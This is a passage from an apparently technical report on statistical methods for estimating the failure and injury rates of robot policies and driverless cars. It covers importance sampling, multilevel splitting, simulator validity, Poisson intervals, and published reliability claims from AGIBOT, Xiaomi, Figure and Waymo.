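Liao and colleagues tested this with a robot arm that picked up a block, set a cup upright, or took the lid off a pot and put a block inside. They varied the object's position on an 11 × 11 grid, the height of the table (three settings) and the camera view (three settings). They excluded positions that the arm could not reach or where objects overlapped, which left 2,331 combinations across the three tasks. They ran all of them on the physical robot, at about a minute each, to map the policy's performance completely.

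They then replayed these recorded results to see how quickly different methods could reconstruct the map with a budget of 100 trials per task. The procedure begins by testing 30 random conditions. A statistical model fitted to those results predicts the score for every untested condition and the uncertainty of each prediction. A selection rule picks the condition whose result should be most informative, the evaluator runs that trial, and the model updates its predictions.

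The best combination trained several neural networks on the same results and chose conditions where each network's prediction was confident but the predictions disagreed. If all the predictions are equally uncertain, the outcome may just be noisy, and another trial would add little information. Confident disagreement suggests that a trial could show which predictions are right.

Choosing trials this way typically took 20 to 40 fewer trials out of 100 to match the best accuracy of random testing. Some of that gain may come from better prediction models, because the random-testing baseline used a different model from some of the active methods. The replay also assumed that a condition always produces the same score, although behaviour in repeated trials had been fairly consistent.

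The resulting map is more useful than a single success rate. The policy was most sensitive to the object's position, then to the camera view, and least to the table height. It also did much worse with the table at its lowest setting than at its highest, despite equal amounts of training data for both.

The success rate among the chosen trials is not an estimate of the overall success rate, because the selection rule favours uncertain conditions. The binomial intervals do not apply to these trials either. The evaluator has to rely on the model's predictions for untested conditions.

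Those predictions work best when similar conditions give similar results. On the block task, 100 trials leave 704 of 804 conditions untested. If the robot drops the block in only one of the 804, random testing has a 12% chance of including it. If the results all around that condition are good, the model will probably predict success there, and active testing will be unlikely to select it. Liao and colleagues found that active testing picks similar conditions each time, which makes its results more consistent, but a second evaluation could therefore miss the same failure.

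### When no paired trial fails

Suppose a policy causes no dangerous failures in 50 paired trials, either on the robot or in the simulator, and then causes one failure in 1,000 further simulated trials. The paired scores all match, so the correction is zero and the estimated failure rate is 0.1%. The variance formula gives this estimate a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. With 1,000 failures in a million further simulated trials, the standard deviation would shrink to 0.003 points.

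This precision is false for the same reason as that of a Wald interval, which has zero width when every trial succeeds. The physical trials are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 5.8%, and the simulated trials can lower that bound only if there is reason to believe that the simulator reproduces the robot's dangerous failures.

The pairs provide almost no evidence about whether the simulator fails in the same conditions as the robot. Two simulators could both have the correct failure rate, 1 in 1,000, even if one fails in exactly the same conditions as the robot and the other fails only where the robot succeeds. Fifty pairs would contain no failures, simulated or physical, 95% of the time with the first simulator and 90% of the time with the second, so most evaluators would see the same clean record with either one.

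When failures are rare, a simulator helps only if more than half of its failures occur in conditions where the robot fails too. Let q be the robot's failure rate, s the simulator's, and b the probability that both fail in the same pair. The variance of the physical results is about q. The variance of the differences between physical and simulated results is about q + s − 2b, which is smaller than q only if b is greater than s/2. With random pairs, observing 20 physical failures at a rate of 1 in 1,000 would take about 20,000 physical trials, or more than 800 hours.

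Good agreement on ordinary success rates cannot replace this evidence. *PrimeSim*'s average error of 2.8 points is small for a policy that succeeds 80% of the time, but it is 28 times the rate of a failure that happens once in 1,000 trials. In SureSim's third experiment, where π0 averaged 0.98, the simulator did not help even with ordinary failures. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a policy's risk profile among the things a video simulator should preserve, but its main measure of agreement is the correlation between success rates.

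Simulators may also miss failures. Video models learn mostly from successful demonstrations, and *DreamTrue* (2026) found that its baseline model often showed the robot completing a task after a failed grasp. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* tested six video models on 100 successful and 100 failed runs, and all six followed the robot's movements less accurately in the failed runs. The two sets of runs came from different sources, which may explain part of the gap. Physics simulators can have a similar bias. Badithela and colleagues adjusted the simulated lighting to maximize the policy's performance, which is a sensible way to remove failures that occur only in simulation but could also remove real ones.

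An evaluator can check the simulator's predicted failures with fairly little work by recreating a random 20 of them with dummy hands and cold pans. If the robot fails in 15, most of the predicted failures are probably real. Failures that the simulator misses are much harder to find, because they are scattered among the conditions where it predicts success.

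## Searching for rare failures and estimating how likely they are

Most random simulated trials of a good policy succeed and reveal little about rare failures. A directed search uses earlier results to choose conditions where failure looks likely, so it can find many more failures in the same number of runs. Because the search favors those conditions, the number of failures it finds does not measure how often the policy fails.

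Suppose a search returns 100 simulated failures of a robot that moves hot pans. In 95 of them, a lamp flickers while the pan has a glass lid, a combination that occurs in one task in a million. In the other five, a towel hangs over the handle, which happens in one task in 500. If the robot drops the pan every time in both situations, the towel will cause 2,000 times as many drops in use as the lamp, so ranking the problems by how often the search found them would put them in the wrong order.

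An engineer fixing bugs may need only one example of each failure, but estimating risk also requires knowing how often the conditions for each failure arise. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, note that searches for any failure at all often return exotic scenarios, which do little to help engineers decide what to fix first.

### Importance sampling

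Importance sampling tests the dangerous conditions more often than they occur in use, then reduces the weight of each result to compensate. Let P(x) be the probability of condition x in use and q(x) its probability in the test. After N trials, the estimate is

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × Σ F(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where F is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. A condition tested 100 times too often gets a weight of 1/100.

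Suppose the handle is wet in one task out of 1,000, and the robot drops the pan in half of those tasks but never otherwise. The true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, or 0.05%. In 200 ordinary trials, the evaluator has a 90% chance of seeing no drops. If the evaluator instead wets the handle in half of the 200 trials, the robot will drop the pan about 50 times. Each drop has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002/200 = 0.05%. Its standard deviation is about 0.006 percentage points. Ordinary sampling would need about 133,000 trials to match that precision.

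That gain depends on knowing where the failures are. Suppose the robot also drops the pan whenever steam fogs its camera, which happens in one task out of 500. The true failure rate is then 0.25%. The evaluator hasn't thought of steam, and the test distribution includes a fogged camera in only one trial out of 10,000. In 98% of such tests, no trial has a fogged camera, and the estimate stays close to 0.05%, a fifth of the true rate. In most of the other 2%, a single drop with a weight of 20 raises the estimate to about 10%. The average over many tests is correct, but almost every individual estimate is badly wrong, usually with a small standard deviation that makes it look reliable.

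If the system can fail in fog but the test distribution never includes fog, the estimated failure rate will be wrong even on average. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) therefore requires the test distribution to cover every condition in which the system can fail. Evaluators often ensure this by mixing in some trials from the ordinary distribution. If a tenth of the trials come from the ordinary distribution, no trial's importance weight can exceed 10.

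*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes guarantees that hold for a limited number of weighted samples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tool for such guarantees, gives a margin of error that grows with the largest possible weight. With a largest weight of 20 and 200 trials, that margin exceeds 100 percentage points, so the inequality would rightly give no reassurance about the pan robot.

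### Learning where a driving system crashes

Researchers developed much of this approach for driverless cars. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) simulated six cars on a stretch of motorway in California. It modelled the other five drivers' behaviour from recorded traffic and measured danger by the shortest time to collision in each run.

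Their search used the cross-entropy method, which runs a batch of simulations, picks out the most dangerous few percent, and shifts the test distribution towards conditions like those. After many rounds, scenarios drawn from the distribution had the test car boxed in and the cars behind it going 20% faster. The team then ran a final set of simulations from this distribution and weighted the results.

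For one driving policy and a very short time to collision, 100,000 weighted simulations gave an estimate of 20 dangerous events per million runs, with a standard error of 9. The same number of ordinary simulations also gave 20, with a standard error of 14. But learning the test distribution had taken another 500,000 simulations. Using all 600,000 for ordinary sampling would have reduced the standard error to about 5, so the search was less efficient than ordinary sampling in this case.

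It did better on a camera-based policy, where learning took only 20,000 simulations. With 50,000 further runs, the standard error was 18 per million, compared with 46 per million for 50,000 ordinary runs. Ordinary sampling would still have had a larger standard error with the extra 20,000 runs.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) traces the method to work by Kahn and Harris in 1951. The method needs a score for how close each run came to failure, such as the smallest distance between a robot's gripper and a dummy hand.

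Suppose the gripper comes within 20 cm of the hand in 10% of simulated runs. Among those, it comes within 8 cm in 10%, and among those, within 2 cm in 10%. Finally, it touches the hand in 10% of the runs that come within 2 cm. The probability of contact is the product:

P(contact) = P(under 20 cm) × P(under 8 cm, given under 20) × P(under 2 cm, given under 8) × P(contact, given under 2) = 0.1⁴ = 1 in 10,000

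To estimate each factor, the evaluator starts with perhaps 1,000 random runs and keeps the 100 that came closest to the hand. The program copies these until there are 1,000 again, makes small random changes to the copies, and reruns them. It accepts a change only if the gripper still comes within the current distance, and it favours changes that are likely in ordinary use. It then keeps the closest 100 of the new runs and repeats the process until some runs touch the hand.

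With 1,000 independent runs at each of the four stages, the estimate would have a standard deviation of about 19% of the true rate. Ordinary sampling would need about 278,000 runs for the same precision. The real gain is smaller because the copies resemble the runs they came from. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) warns that too few samples per stage can make the final estimate very inaccurate.

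Norden and colleagues used splitting to test OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system, in ten-second motorway simulations. They counted a run as a failure if the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds. The failure rate was about 1 in 10,000 runs, equivalent to one failure in 1,250 miles. Splitting reduced the variance by up to a factor of ten compared with ordinary sampling for the rarest events, but ordinary sampling was more efficient for events more common than 1 in 1,000.

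They then trained a generative model on the failures and used it for importance sampling, which reduced the variance by about a factor of 100. The search also showed that the car crashed because low sun or heavy rain made the vision system's estimate of the position of the car ahead uncertain, and the planning software didn't allow enough for that uncertainty. However, the simulator had no radar, which most cars with OpenPilot used, so the rate on real roads could be quite different.

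Splitting works best when the score worsens gradually as conditions approach a failure. If the gripper lunges at the hand in one unusual arrangement but stays well clear in all similar ones, small changes to the worst-scoring runs are unlikely to produce that arrangement. Learned test distributions have a similar weakness. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) warns that the learning step may never converge and that the resulting estimates can have unbounded error.

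### Weighted trials of learned robot policies

He, Tian and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to learned robot policies in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*. They trained a small neural network on earlier successes and failures to score how risky each condition is. They also used the network to help choose training data for an improved policy and conditions for testing it.

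In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot walked over bumps and hollows. From about 120,000 weighted runs, the team estimated that the original policy failed in 3.58 of every 10,000 runs and the improved one in 1.47. Ordinary sampling would have produced about 43 failures of the original policy in that many runs. The weighted test produced at least 681, giving the team many more to study. Failures included getting stuck or running out of time as well as falls and hard collisions, so these rates don't measure dangerous failures alone.

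He and colleagues also tested a physical arm on the task of putting a banana on a plate. They trained their risk network on 99 recorded attempts, using only the positions of the banana and the plate in the first camera image as inputs. Over 50 weighted trials, the original policy had an estimated failure rate of 11.2%, with a 95% interval of 6.2% to 16.7%. Fifty ordinary trials with the same observed rate would give a Wilson interval of about 5% to 23%.

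The narrower interval is less reliable than it looks, because the team calculated it by repeatedly resampling the 50 trials, which can't account for a heavily weighted failure that didn't occur in them. If a tenth of the test distribution was uniform, as it was when they collected training data, an arrangement that the network considered safe could have a weight of nearly 10. One failure there would have added almost 20 percentage points to the estimate. The uneven weights reduced the effective sample size to only 12.4, and He and colleagues themselves call the physical estimates imprecise.

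Extending this approach to injuries would be much harder. A risk network learns from failures, and a laboratory may have no examples of dangerous ones. If the network learns from missed grasps instead, it will direct the trials towards arrangements where the robot misses the banana, which may be unrelated to those where it would hit someone. Testing dangerous conditions on purpose also raises the chance of damage, so He and colleagues limited the disturbances and kept people away from the robot.

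### Sampling near the boundary between success and failure

Another approach is to map the boundary between conditions where a robot mostly succeeds and those where it mostly fails. Kim (2026) did this in *ROBOGATE* with a simulated arm that picked up and placed objects. The tests varied eight properties, including the object's mass, friction and size, and the number of obstacles.

The first stage spread 10,000 runs evenly over the whole range of conditions. Kim then divided the range of each continuous property into ten bins and looked for those where the arm succeeded 30% to 70% of the time. The second stage added 10,000 runs in the region where these ranges overlapped, with extra runs for heavy, slippery objects.

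The arm succeeded in 33.3% of the first set of runs and 63.9% of the second. Both sets used the same controller, so the difference comes from the choice of conditions. Neither figure estimates the success rate in a factory, because Kim did not weight the conditions by how often they would occur there.

Kim used the results to fit a formula that predicts failure. Given one random success and one random failure, the formula fitted to the first stage gave the failure a higher predicted risk 75.4% of the time. Using both stages raised this to 78.0%, but it also doubled the amount of data, so the improvement may not be due to boundary sampling. Kim also reports 75.4% for 20,000 evenly spread runs, but this is identical to the figure for the first 10,000, which makes the comparison hard to trust.

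The model also gives the friction needed for a 50% success rate at each mass. For a one-kilogram object, this is 0.62 according to the paper's text but 0.82 according to its formula. An operator who relied on the lower figure would accept objects for which the model predicts a success rate below 50%.

The boundary search used a scripted controller, not a learned policy. Kim also ran seven learned models on a separate set of 68 fixed scenarios, and all seven failed every scenario. One had scored 97.65% in a different simulator, which is strong evidence that a high score in one simulator may not carry over to another. But because the models always failed, these runs had no boundary between success and failure to map. Kim plans 500 physical trials and reports none so far.

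A 50% boundary is also the wrong target for rare failures. If a good policy drops a pan once in 1,000 trials throughout its normal range of conditions, no part of that range will have a success rate between 30% and 70%. Boundary sampling would then concentrate on extreme conditions and could miss the failures that matter in daily use.

### Predicting failures from edited photographs

Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, try to predict which changes in a robot's surroundings will make its policy fail, without running the robot under those changes. Red teaming means deliberately looking for a system's weaknesses. Their method needs only camera images from ordinary operation, not a physics simulator.

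An image generator edits about 100 of these images for each change, such as blue lighting or a person added beside the table. A second model checks that the edits match the instructions. The policy then processes each edited image, and the program measures how far the policy's internal representation of it is from those of familiar images.

The team sets a distance threshold using the policy's known success rate. Both policies succeeded in about 65% of ordinary trials, so they set the threshold to flag about 35% of ordinary images as unfamiliar. If the program flags 90% of the images after an edit, the predicted success rate is 10%.

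More than 500 physical trials tested the predictions, with at least 20 for each of 12 changes and two policies. The predicted and measured success rates differed by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other, with rank correlations of 0.8 and 0.7. Raising or lowering the table by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing nearby made little difference. The method correctly predicted that table height would matter much more.

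At a true rate of 50%, rates measured from 20 trials are off by about 9 points on average. The first policy's error could therefore be mostly measurement noise, but the second policy's error is too large for that.

The team also used the predictions to choose new training data. They collected about an hour of demonstrations under each of the three changes predicted to hurt performance most, then retrained one policy. Its success rate under those changes rose by a factor of two to seven. The policy also improved under other lighting and background colours, without new data for them.

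The method can't detect changes that the camera doesn't show, such as a heavier object that looks the same. It also can't estimate very low failure rates, because with 100 images per change, the smallest nonzero rate it can predict is 1%. It predicts task success, not safety.

### What a deployment guarantee covers

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) combines boundary search with a formal guarantee. The system approves a policy, rejects it or makes no decision, in which case a conventional controller takes over. The tests used simulated papermaking and chemical plants, not robots.

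Under the guarantee, a policy drawn at random from a given pool has at most a 10% chance of being both unsafe and approved. A policy counts as unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of simulated conditions drawn from a stated distribution, which the paper calls the deployment contract. An approved policy can still have more than a 10% chance of being unsafe. If the system approved only 20 of 100 policies, 10 of those 20 could be unsafe without breaking the guarantee.

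In the experiments, 4.4% of approved policies were unsafe. When actual conditions differed from the contract by 30%, the figure rose to 19.4%. Even with a perfect contract, a 5% limit would be far too high for injuries.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are more common than accidents, and researchers can use extreme value theory to estimate the probability of an accident from data on near misses. Road-safety researchers use it to estimate crash risk from near misses between vehicles, often measured by time to collision. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes studies that did this with sensor data from self-driving cars in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

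*Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025) describes two common versions of extreme value analysis. One fits a curve to the worst value in each fixed period, and the other fits a curve to every value beyond a high threshold. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) gives formulas for collision probability under both.

For a robot, the score could be the greatest force it exerts in each trial. Above a high threshold u, the theory says that the tail usually follows the generalized Pareto distribution:

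P(force > x) = P(force > u) × (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale of the tail, and ξ sets its shape. If ξ is positive, the probability of exceeding a given force falls slowly as that force increases. If ξ is negative, there is a maximum possible force. If ξ is zero, the last factor becomes e^(−(x − u)/σ).

Suppose the force exceeds 30 newtons in 50 of 1,000 trials, and 100 newtons would cause an injury. With σ fixed at 10 newtons, the estimated injury rate depends heavily on ξ:

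| ξ | Estimated chance of exceeding 100 newtons |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | Zero (the maximum is 80 newtons) |
| 0 | About 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.2 | About 1 in 1,600 |

With fifty values above the threshold, the estimate of ξ has a standard error of about 0.14, so the data could easily be consistent with all three rows. Extrapolation can therefore give a precise-looking number even when, given the data, the true rate could be anything from no injuries to one every few months at 20 tasks a day.

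Like the danger scores described earlier, the calculation works only if mild and severe events have the same cause. Suppose the ordinary forces come from small errors in judging the height of the table, but once in 5,000 trials the robot mistakes a hand for a sponge and presses with 200 newtons. There is an 82% chance that this never happens in 1,000 trials, in which case the fitted curve would describe only the height errors. With ξ at zero, the curve would give an injury rate of 1 in 22,000, when the true rate is about 1 in 4,100.

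### Conditions missing from the list

All these estimates depend on a list of possible conditions and how often each occurs. In the pan example, if handles are wet in one task out of 100 instead of the assumed one in 1,000, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate. O'Kelly and colleagues say their probability is meaningful only to the extent that researchers can estimate ordinary traffic conditions from data. A search with the wrong frequencies can still find real failures.

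No search can find failures in conditions missing from its list, such as the child's hand on the worktop in the earlier example. He and colleagues' 10,000 candidate arrangements varied the positions of a banana and a plate, and none included a hand. The possible effect on the overall failure rate is easy to bound:

overall failure rate ≤ failure rate on the list + share of tasks outside the list

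Suppose a search shows that a home robot fails dangerously once in a million tasks under the listed conditions, and the list covers 99.9% of tasks. The overall rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, because the robot might fail dangerously on every task outside the list. To meet the ten-year target of 1 in 73,000, tasks outside the list would have to be rarer than 1 in 73,000, or the robot would have to handle most of them safely.

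By the same rule of three, showing that they are that rare would take about 219,000 randomly chosen household tasks, all covered by the list. These could be recordings of people doing their own housework, which would be much safer and cheaper than robot trials. But reviewers would have to notice what the list had left out. If the list didn't mention whether the stove was still hot, and the cameras couldn't show it, reviewers couldn't tell a task beside a hot stove from one beside a cold stove.

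## Records from long runs, deployed robots and driverless cars

A robot in daily use encounters conditions that nobody thought to list, as often as they really occur. A record of both its failures and its hours of use therefore covers the real operating distribution, which a laboratory test can only imitate. Driverless cars now have such a record, covering hundreds of millions of miles. For robots that handle objects, the public evidence comes mostly from runs lasting between an hour and a few months, and companies often publish successes without saying how much the robots were used.

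### From failures per trial to failures per hour

Continuous work doesn't always divide neatly into trials, so engineers count failures per hour or per mile. The usual model assumes that failures occur at a constant rate λ (lambda) and that one failure doesn't make another more likely. Divide T hours into n very short slices, each with a failure probability of λT/n. The number of failures then follows the binomial distribution, and as the slices get shorter it approaches the Poisson distribution:

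P(k) = e^(−λT) × (λT)^k / k!

Here λT is the expected number of failures in T hours, and the chance of having none is e^(−λT).

The exact 95% interval works like Clopper–Pearson, with Poisson probabilities in place of binomial ones. Dividing both limits by the exposure gives an interval for the rate.

| Failures observed | 95% interval for the expected number | One-sided 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
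| 0 | 0–3.7 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 0.03–5.6 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 0.6–8.8 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 4.8–18.4 | 17.0 |
| 26 | 17.0–38.1 | 36.1 |
| 100 | 81.4–121.6 | 118.1 |

Suppose a robot works an eight-hour shift without a stoppage. The 95% upper confidence bound on its rate is 3.0 stoppages per shift, so the mean time between stoppages is more than about 2.7 hours at that confidence. A robot that stops once every eight hours on average gets through a shift without stopping 37% of the time. Showing at the same confidence that the mean time is above eight hours takes 24 hours without a stoppage.

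The Poisson model assumes a constant failure rate, which is a strong assumption for machines that heat up and wear out. Under this model, 24 robots working for one hour each count as the same evidence as one robot working for 24 hours, but only the second test could reveal a motor that overheats after ten hours.

### An hour of packing boxes

Tommoro Robotics tested its policy Habilis-β on a two-armed humanoid that took objects from two bins and dropped them into boxes moving along a conveyor. *Habilis-β* (2026) describes a protocol in which the robot repeats the task for an hour, and people reset the scene only when the robot can't continue. They record an intervention whenever the robot exceeds the time limit for one cycle or the operator aborts the attempt, for example with the emergency stop.

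The robot completed 124 cycles in the hour, with an average of 137.4 seconds between interventions. That implies 26 interventions, which matches the reported success rate of 82.7% (124 out of 150). The exact Poisson interval for the mean time between interventions is 94 to 212 seconds.

One hour is enough to show that the robot needs frequent help, but it's short for comparing how often different policies need it. The team also trained π0.5, a general-purpose policy, on the same kind of data, and it needed 38 interventions. If the two policies had the same intervention rate, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in six. The evidence that their success rates differ is much stronger, because π0.5 completed only 79 of 117 attempts.

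Counting failures per hour instead of per attempt can change which policy looks better. In simulation, speeding up the demonstrations that Habilis-β learned from raised its output from about 250 tasks an hour to 573 and its success rate slightly, from 76.8% to 78.5%. But the mean time between interventions fell from 72 seconds to 39, because the faster robot made many more attempts. A factory that needs 1,000 boxes packed should care about failures per box, while someone who stands beside the robot for a whole shift should care about dangerous failures per hour.

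The interval above also assumes that interventions don't cluster, but the protocol's rules suggest that they can. After five interventions in a row, staff shuffle the bins in case the objects have settled into an awkward pile. If the robot fails three times in a row with less than a tenth of the stock left, they refill the bins. These rules shorten streaks of failures that an unattended robot would have to get through by itself.

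The measure also weights every intervention equally. The team logged missed time limits and aborts separately, but 26 late boxes and 26 emergency stops would produce the same mean time.

### Starting each task where the last one ended

In *ScaleEvals*, Sandhu, Sick and colleagues (2026) ran trials without manual resets. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text as input, writes an instruction based on what is on the table and a checklist for scoring the attempt. The robot attempts the task, and a second model scores the video. The next task starts with the objects wherever the robot left them, and acrylic walls keep them within reach.

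Each robot station ran 23 trials an hour, compared with 14.8 in manual testing. Across more than 3,000 trials on two types of robot, every 100 trials took five minutes of human work instead of four hours.

However, successive trials are no longer independent. If a policy knocks over a cup, its next task may involve a cup lying on its side, so a clumsy policy can make its own test harder. Sandhu and colleagues matched tasks of similar difficulty and alternated between policies in some runs, but they acknowledge that this only reduces the dependence.

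A simple model shows the possible effect. Let r be the correlation between the outcomes of consecutive trials, and suppose it falls to r² for trials two apart, r³ for trials three apart, and so on. Over a long run, the variance of the observed success rate grows by a factor of

(1 + r) / (1 − r)

If r is 0.3, the factor is 1.86, so each policy's 350 trials in the main ranking would carry about as much information as 188 independent ones. The same correction applies to a factory shift in which a badly placed part makes the next one harder to pick up.

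The method worked well for ranking policies. Its scores for five policies had a correlation of 0.94 with their average progress in separate tests with manual resets. But the absolute success rates differed greatly between the two kinds of trial. The best policy succeeded in 13.1% of the reset-free trials and 31.6% of the manual ones, and another policy succeeded in 0.6% and 12.5%. The tasks differed too, so the missing resets may explain only part of the gap.

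Automatic scoring is a bigger problem for rare failures. The scoring model matched human scores on 90.7% of checklist items, but a third of the items it marked as achieved had not been. A model that tends to mark failed items as achieved will hide some of the failures a long run is supposed to find.

The system also avoids dangerous tasks. The instructions to the task-writing model forbid pouring liquids and cutting, and the robot operates under speed and force limits. These precautions are sensible, but because of them, even thousands of hours of such testing would not expose the robot to knives or hot liquids.

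### Company figures from factories and shops

Warehouse robots have much more operating experience than any laboratory robot, but little of the data is public. In their February 2026 review for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain put the reliability of commercial warehouse picking at over 99%, possibly 99.9%, based on interviews with roboticists. A robot that makes 5,000 picks a day would fail 50 times a day at 99% reliability and 5 times at 99.9%. Without counts of picks and failures, nobody can calculate a confidence interval for either figure.

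A reliability figure also depends on whether the operators count calls for help as failures or leave them out. Amazon's Vulcan, one of the robots in the review, signals for human help when it can't handle an item. Vulcan works in an area without people, so even a very long record from it would contain almost no evidence about injuries.

The Chinese company AGIBOT has published more countable results than most. According to CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026), its G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours at a tablet factory in Nanchang. With no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 1 in 762 tasks, or one error every 2.7 hours at that pace. AGIBOT claims a success rate above 99.9% in a press release carried by the news agency AAP. Showing that at the same confidence level would take 2,995 tasks without an error, so the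 eight-hour run alone is not enough.

The same release gives 19 to 20 seconds per operation, so one robot could complete at most about 1,500 operations in eight hours. Either more than one robot contributed to the 2,283 tasks or one operation counted as more than one task. Converting errors per task into errors per robot-hour requires knowing which.

A six-day livestream from the factory in June was much larger. AGIBOT (2026) reports 64,828 tasks at a success rate of 99.99%. If the company rounded to the nearest 0.01%, there were four to nine failures. With six failures, the 95% interval for the failure rate would run from about 1 in 29,000 to 1 in 5,000, which is strong evidence for a narrow task.

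The exposure in hours is less clear, because AGIBOT reports more than 64 hours of operation and The Robot Report gives about 100 cumulative hours. Over 64 hours, the robots would have completed about 1,000 tasks an hour, more than three times the maximum rate in the April press release. Several robots worked on the line, so the 64 hours are probably clock time, and the robot-hours could be several times higher.

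The high success rate came after engineers had fixed about 60 problems between the first installation and the livestream, according to Yicai Global's *China’s AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes*. Some were sensor errors that had made robots collide. The success rate covers only the six-day run, so it leaves out those collisions, which would matter a great deal in a safety record.

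LeiTech reports AGIBOT's claim that eight robots ran on the line for 105 days, again at 99.99%. If they worked around the clock, that would be 20,160 robot-hours. With no injuries in that time, the upper bound on the injury rate would be one per 6,700 hours. To calculate the actual bound, AGIBOT would need to publish the real hours and the number of injuries.

The autumn 2026 demonstrations took place in less controlled settings, and their records have larger gaps. TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026) reports that six AGIBOT robots staffed a Shanghai store on 2 and 3 November and completed 1,730 tasks, including 683 customer greetings and 147 coffees. The total covers completed tasks, so calculating a success rate would also require the number of attempts.

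Two of the six robots failed the company's assessment. One of them, a cleaning robot, came across a full rubbish bin at night, left its route and went out of the shop. That is one unplanned exit in at most 144 robot-hours, and the 95% interval for the rate is from once in 26 robot-hours to once in 5,700. The report on the event does not state whether the robots had stopped to charge or received human help.

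On 3 November, Xiaomi released a video of humanoid robots sorting car parts for an eight-hour shift at its electric-car factory. *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory* (Maxam, 2026) reports the company's claim that nobody had to intervene. Xiaomi did not give the number of parts or a success rate for the shift. Two robots took part, so the exposure was at most 16 robot-hours, less any charging time. The lower bound on the mean time between interventions is therefore at most about 5.3 robot-hours. Xiaomi adds that the robots corrected problems by themselves, so a count of interventions would miss errors such as dropping a part and picking it up again.

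Figure's founder, Brett Adcock, announced on 19 October that a Figure 03 humanoid had walked on a treadmill for nine days without a break, covering 348 miles (Schock, 2026, *Dauerläufer 🤖 Figure 03*). If failures occur at a constant rate, nine days without one puts the mean time between failures above 72 hours, with 95% confidence. The test is better evidence about wear than a one-day test of nine robots, but it involved only one robot, which handled no objects and encountered no stairs, pets or children.

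Hardware changes also limit how long such evidence stays relevant. Figure AI's *F.02 Decommission* (2026) announced the retirement of the previous model, the company's first to work at BMW, so its factory hours come from a machine that Figure no longer uses.

### Interventions and injuries

When someone stops a robot, nobody learns whether it would have caused a delay or an injury. People intervened 26 times in Habilis-β's one-hour run. If one in 1,000 such interventions prevented an injury, the same robot working unattended would injure someone about every 38 hours. The intervention count would be the same if every intervention had only prevented a delay.

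Developers of driverless cars have tried to fill this gap by working out afterwards what the car would have done if the safety driver hadn't taken over, as Kalra and Paddock explain in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. A robot company could do the same by replaying interventions in simulation, though the result would depend on how well the simulator models contact with people.

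Counts of injuries have the opposite problem: they often come without the hours of use. Suppose the 38,000 or so humanoid robots shipped in the first three quarters of 2026 had caused five reported injuries. The rate would be one injury per 760,000 hours if each robot had worked for 100 hours, but one per 15 million hours if each had worked for 2,000. A rising number of reports could mean that robots are becoming more dangerous, or just that there are more of them.

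Even total hours can mislead. A fenced robot may run for years without coming near anyone, so pooling its hours with those of a robot in a shop would make the shop robot look safer than it is. For injuries to bystanders, the most useful denominator is the time the robot spends moving with a person within reach.

### RAND's calculation for driverless cars

American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were at least as safe. If the cars killed nobody, the zero-failure formula gives

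n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

This distance again follows from the rule of three. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover it.

Estimating the death rate takes far longer than bounding it. The relative margin of error after x deaths is about 1.96/√x, so a margin of 20% requires (1.96/0.2)², or 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

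Kalra and Paddock also considered a fleet whose true death rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers. Showing that it's lower, with 95% confidence and 80% power, would take 11 billion miles of driving. If the true rate were only 5% lower, it would take 215 billion. They concluded that developers couldn't prove their cars were safe by test-driving them before release.

These distances depend heavily on how safe the cars are. For a fleet that causes 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, an exact Poisson test that allows up to two deaths needs about 580 million miles, and the fleet would pass it 87% of the time. A large commercial fleet can drive that far in years rather than centuries. This calculation uses only the miles driven as evidence, and a Bayesian analysis that starts from prior knowledge can give different distances.

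### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, just short of RAND's 275 million. Waymo publishes its crash rates alongside a benchmark, the rate expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

Waymo reports that its rate of crashes that seriously injured or killed someone was 94.82% below the benchmark, or 55 fewer crashes. These figures imply 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58, and the percentages for individual cities give the same total. The expected numbers below are approximate because some published rates are rounded to two decimal places.

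| Area | Million miles | Reduction | Expected crashes | Implied crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 89.5% | 9.5 | 1 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 93.9% | 32.6 | 2 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 100% | 10.1 | 0 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 100% | 3.6 | 0 |
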